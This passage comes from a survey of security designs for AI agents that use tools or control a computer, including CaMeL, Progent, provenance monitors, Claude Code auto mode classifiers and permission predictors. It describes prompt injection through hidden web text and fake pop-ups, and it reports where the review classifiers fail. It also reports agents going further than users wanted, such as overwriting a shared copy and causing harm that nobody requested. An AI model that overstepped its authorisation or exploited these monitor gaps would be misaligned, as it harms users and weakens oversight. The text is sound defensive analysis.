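4. Before each action, the software checks where the data came from and whether a policy allows it to go to that destination.

The planning model never sees the web page, so instructions hidden there can't add a step that opens the terminal, although they could still falsify the figure. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that call tools, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

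Computer use is harder to plan in advance, because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), the planner writes a complete plan with branches for anticipated situations, such as a pop-up. During the task, a model that looks at the screen can choose among the branches but can't add any. An attacker could still draw a fake pop-up that makes the model choose the wrong branch. On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading agents.

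Both versions are therefore secure partly because they are rigid. If the revenue figure has moved to another page, the plan may have no branch for finding it. Michael and Roesner add that CaMeL's policies are built into the system and that nobody had yet adapted them to individual users.

### Policy languages

Progent lets users or developers write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what values. A rule could allow the spreadsheet tool to write only to cell B2 of one file, for example. Ordinary code checks each call, so persuasive text on a web page can't create an exception. In 2025 its developers reported that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little loss in completed tasks.

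The main objection is that somebody has to write the rules. Most people can't write them in a technical language, and Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" even when the choices were in plain English. A model can draft rules from the user's request, but it may make them too broad.

Plain-language rules also have to be matched to the particular tools they cover. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories, so that one rule against deleting things could apply across tools. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

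Rules can also cover where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make each new file, then checks the result against the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Letting the monitor block actions cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss in legitimate work.

Rules of this kind work better for connectors than for screen control. A connector call specifies the file and the cell, whereas software would have to work out what was under the pointer before applying a rule to a click.

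### Classifiers that approve routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to review actions in place of the user. It became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without review.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands, a fast check decides whether anything looks risky.
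3. If so, the model reasons through the action more carefully and allows or blocks it.
4. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

In tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

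A later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the test with human reviewers. If the malicious requests in the worked example were equally easy to recognise, about two a year would get through instead of 17. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so other differences could explain part of the gap.

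Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without it they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its reviewer on.

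In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the early tests, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite a shared copy. Michael and Roesner object that automatic reviewers also give users little insight into their decisions, and that users sometimes can't turn the reviewers off.

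Screen control would be a particular problem for this design. To protect the classifier from hidden instructions, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and Claude's actions but not the results of those actions, which would include screenshots. The classifier presumably couldn't tell a click on "Save" from a click on "Paste" by the coordinates alone. But showing it the screenshots would expose it to any hostile text on the screen.

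### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn from a user's earlier decisions. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) described a phone system that grants appropriate requests, refuses inappropriate ones and asks the user only when it can't decide. For agents, Wu and colleagues built a predictor that combines a user's past choices with those of similar people.

The system matched the user's answer 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests the user would have refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. If it decided only those, someone with 50 requests a day would still answer about 37. Without past choices to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9%.

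These results probably make predicting people's sharing choices look easier than it is. Wu and colleagues tested only answers of "always share" and "never share", leaving out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. They also didn't measure how well the predictor resists attacks or how many tasks an agent completes with it.

Even a correct prediction of the user's answer can be a bad decision. Most of Wu's participants shared more data than the tasks needed, and a predictor that learns from such people will do the same. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study with 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, found that software practitioners varied their scrutiny with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. It therefore advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.
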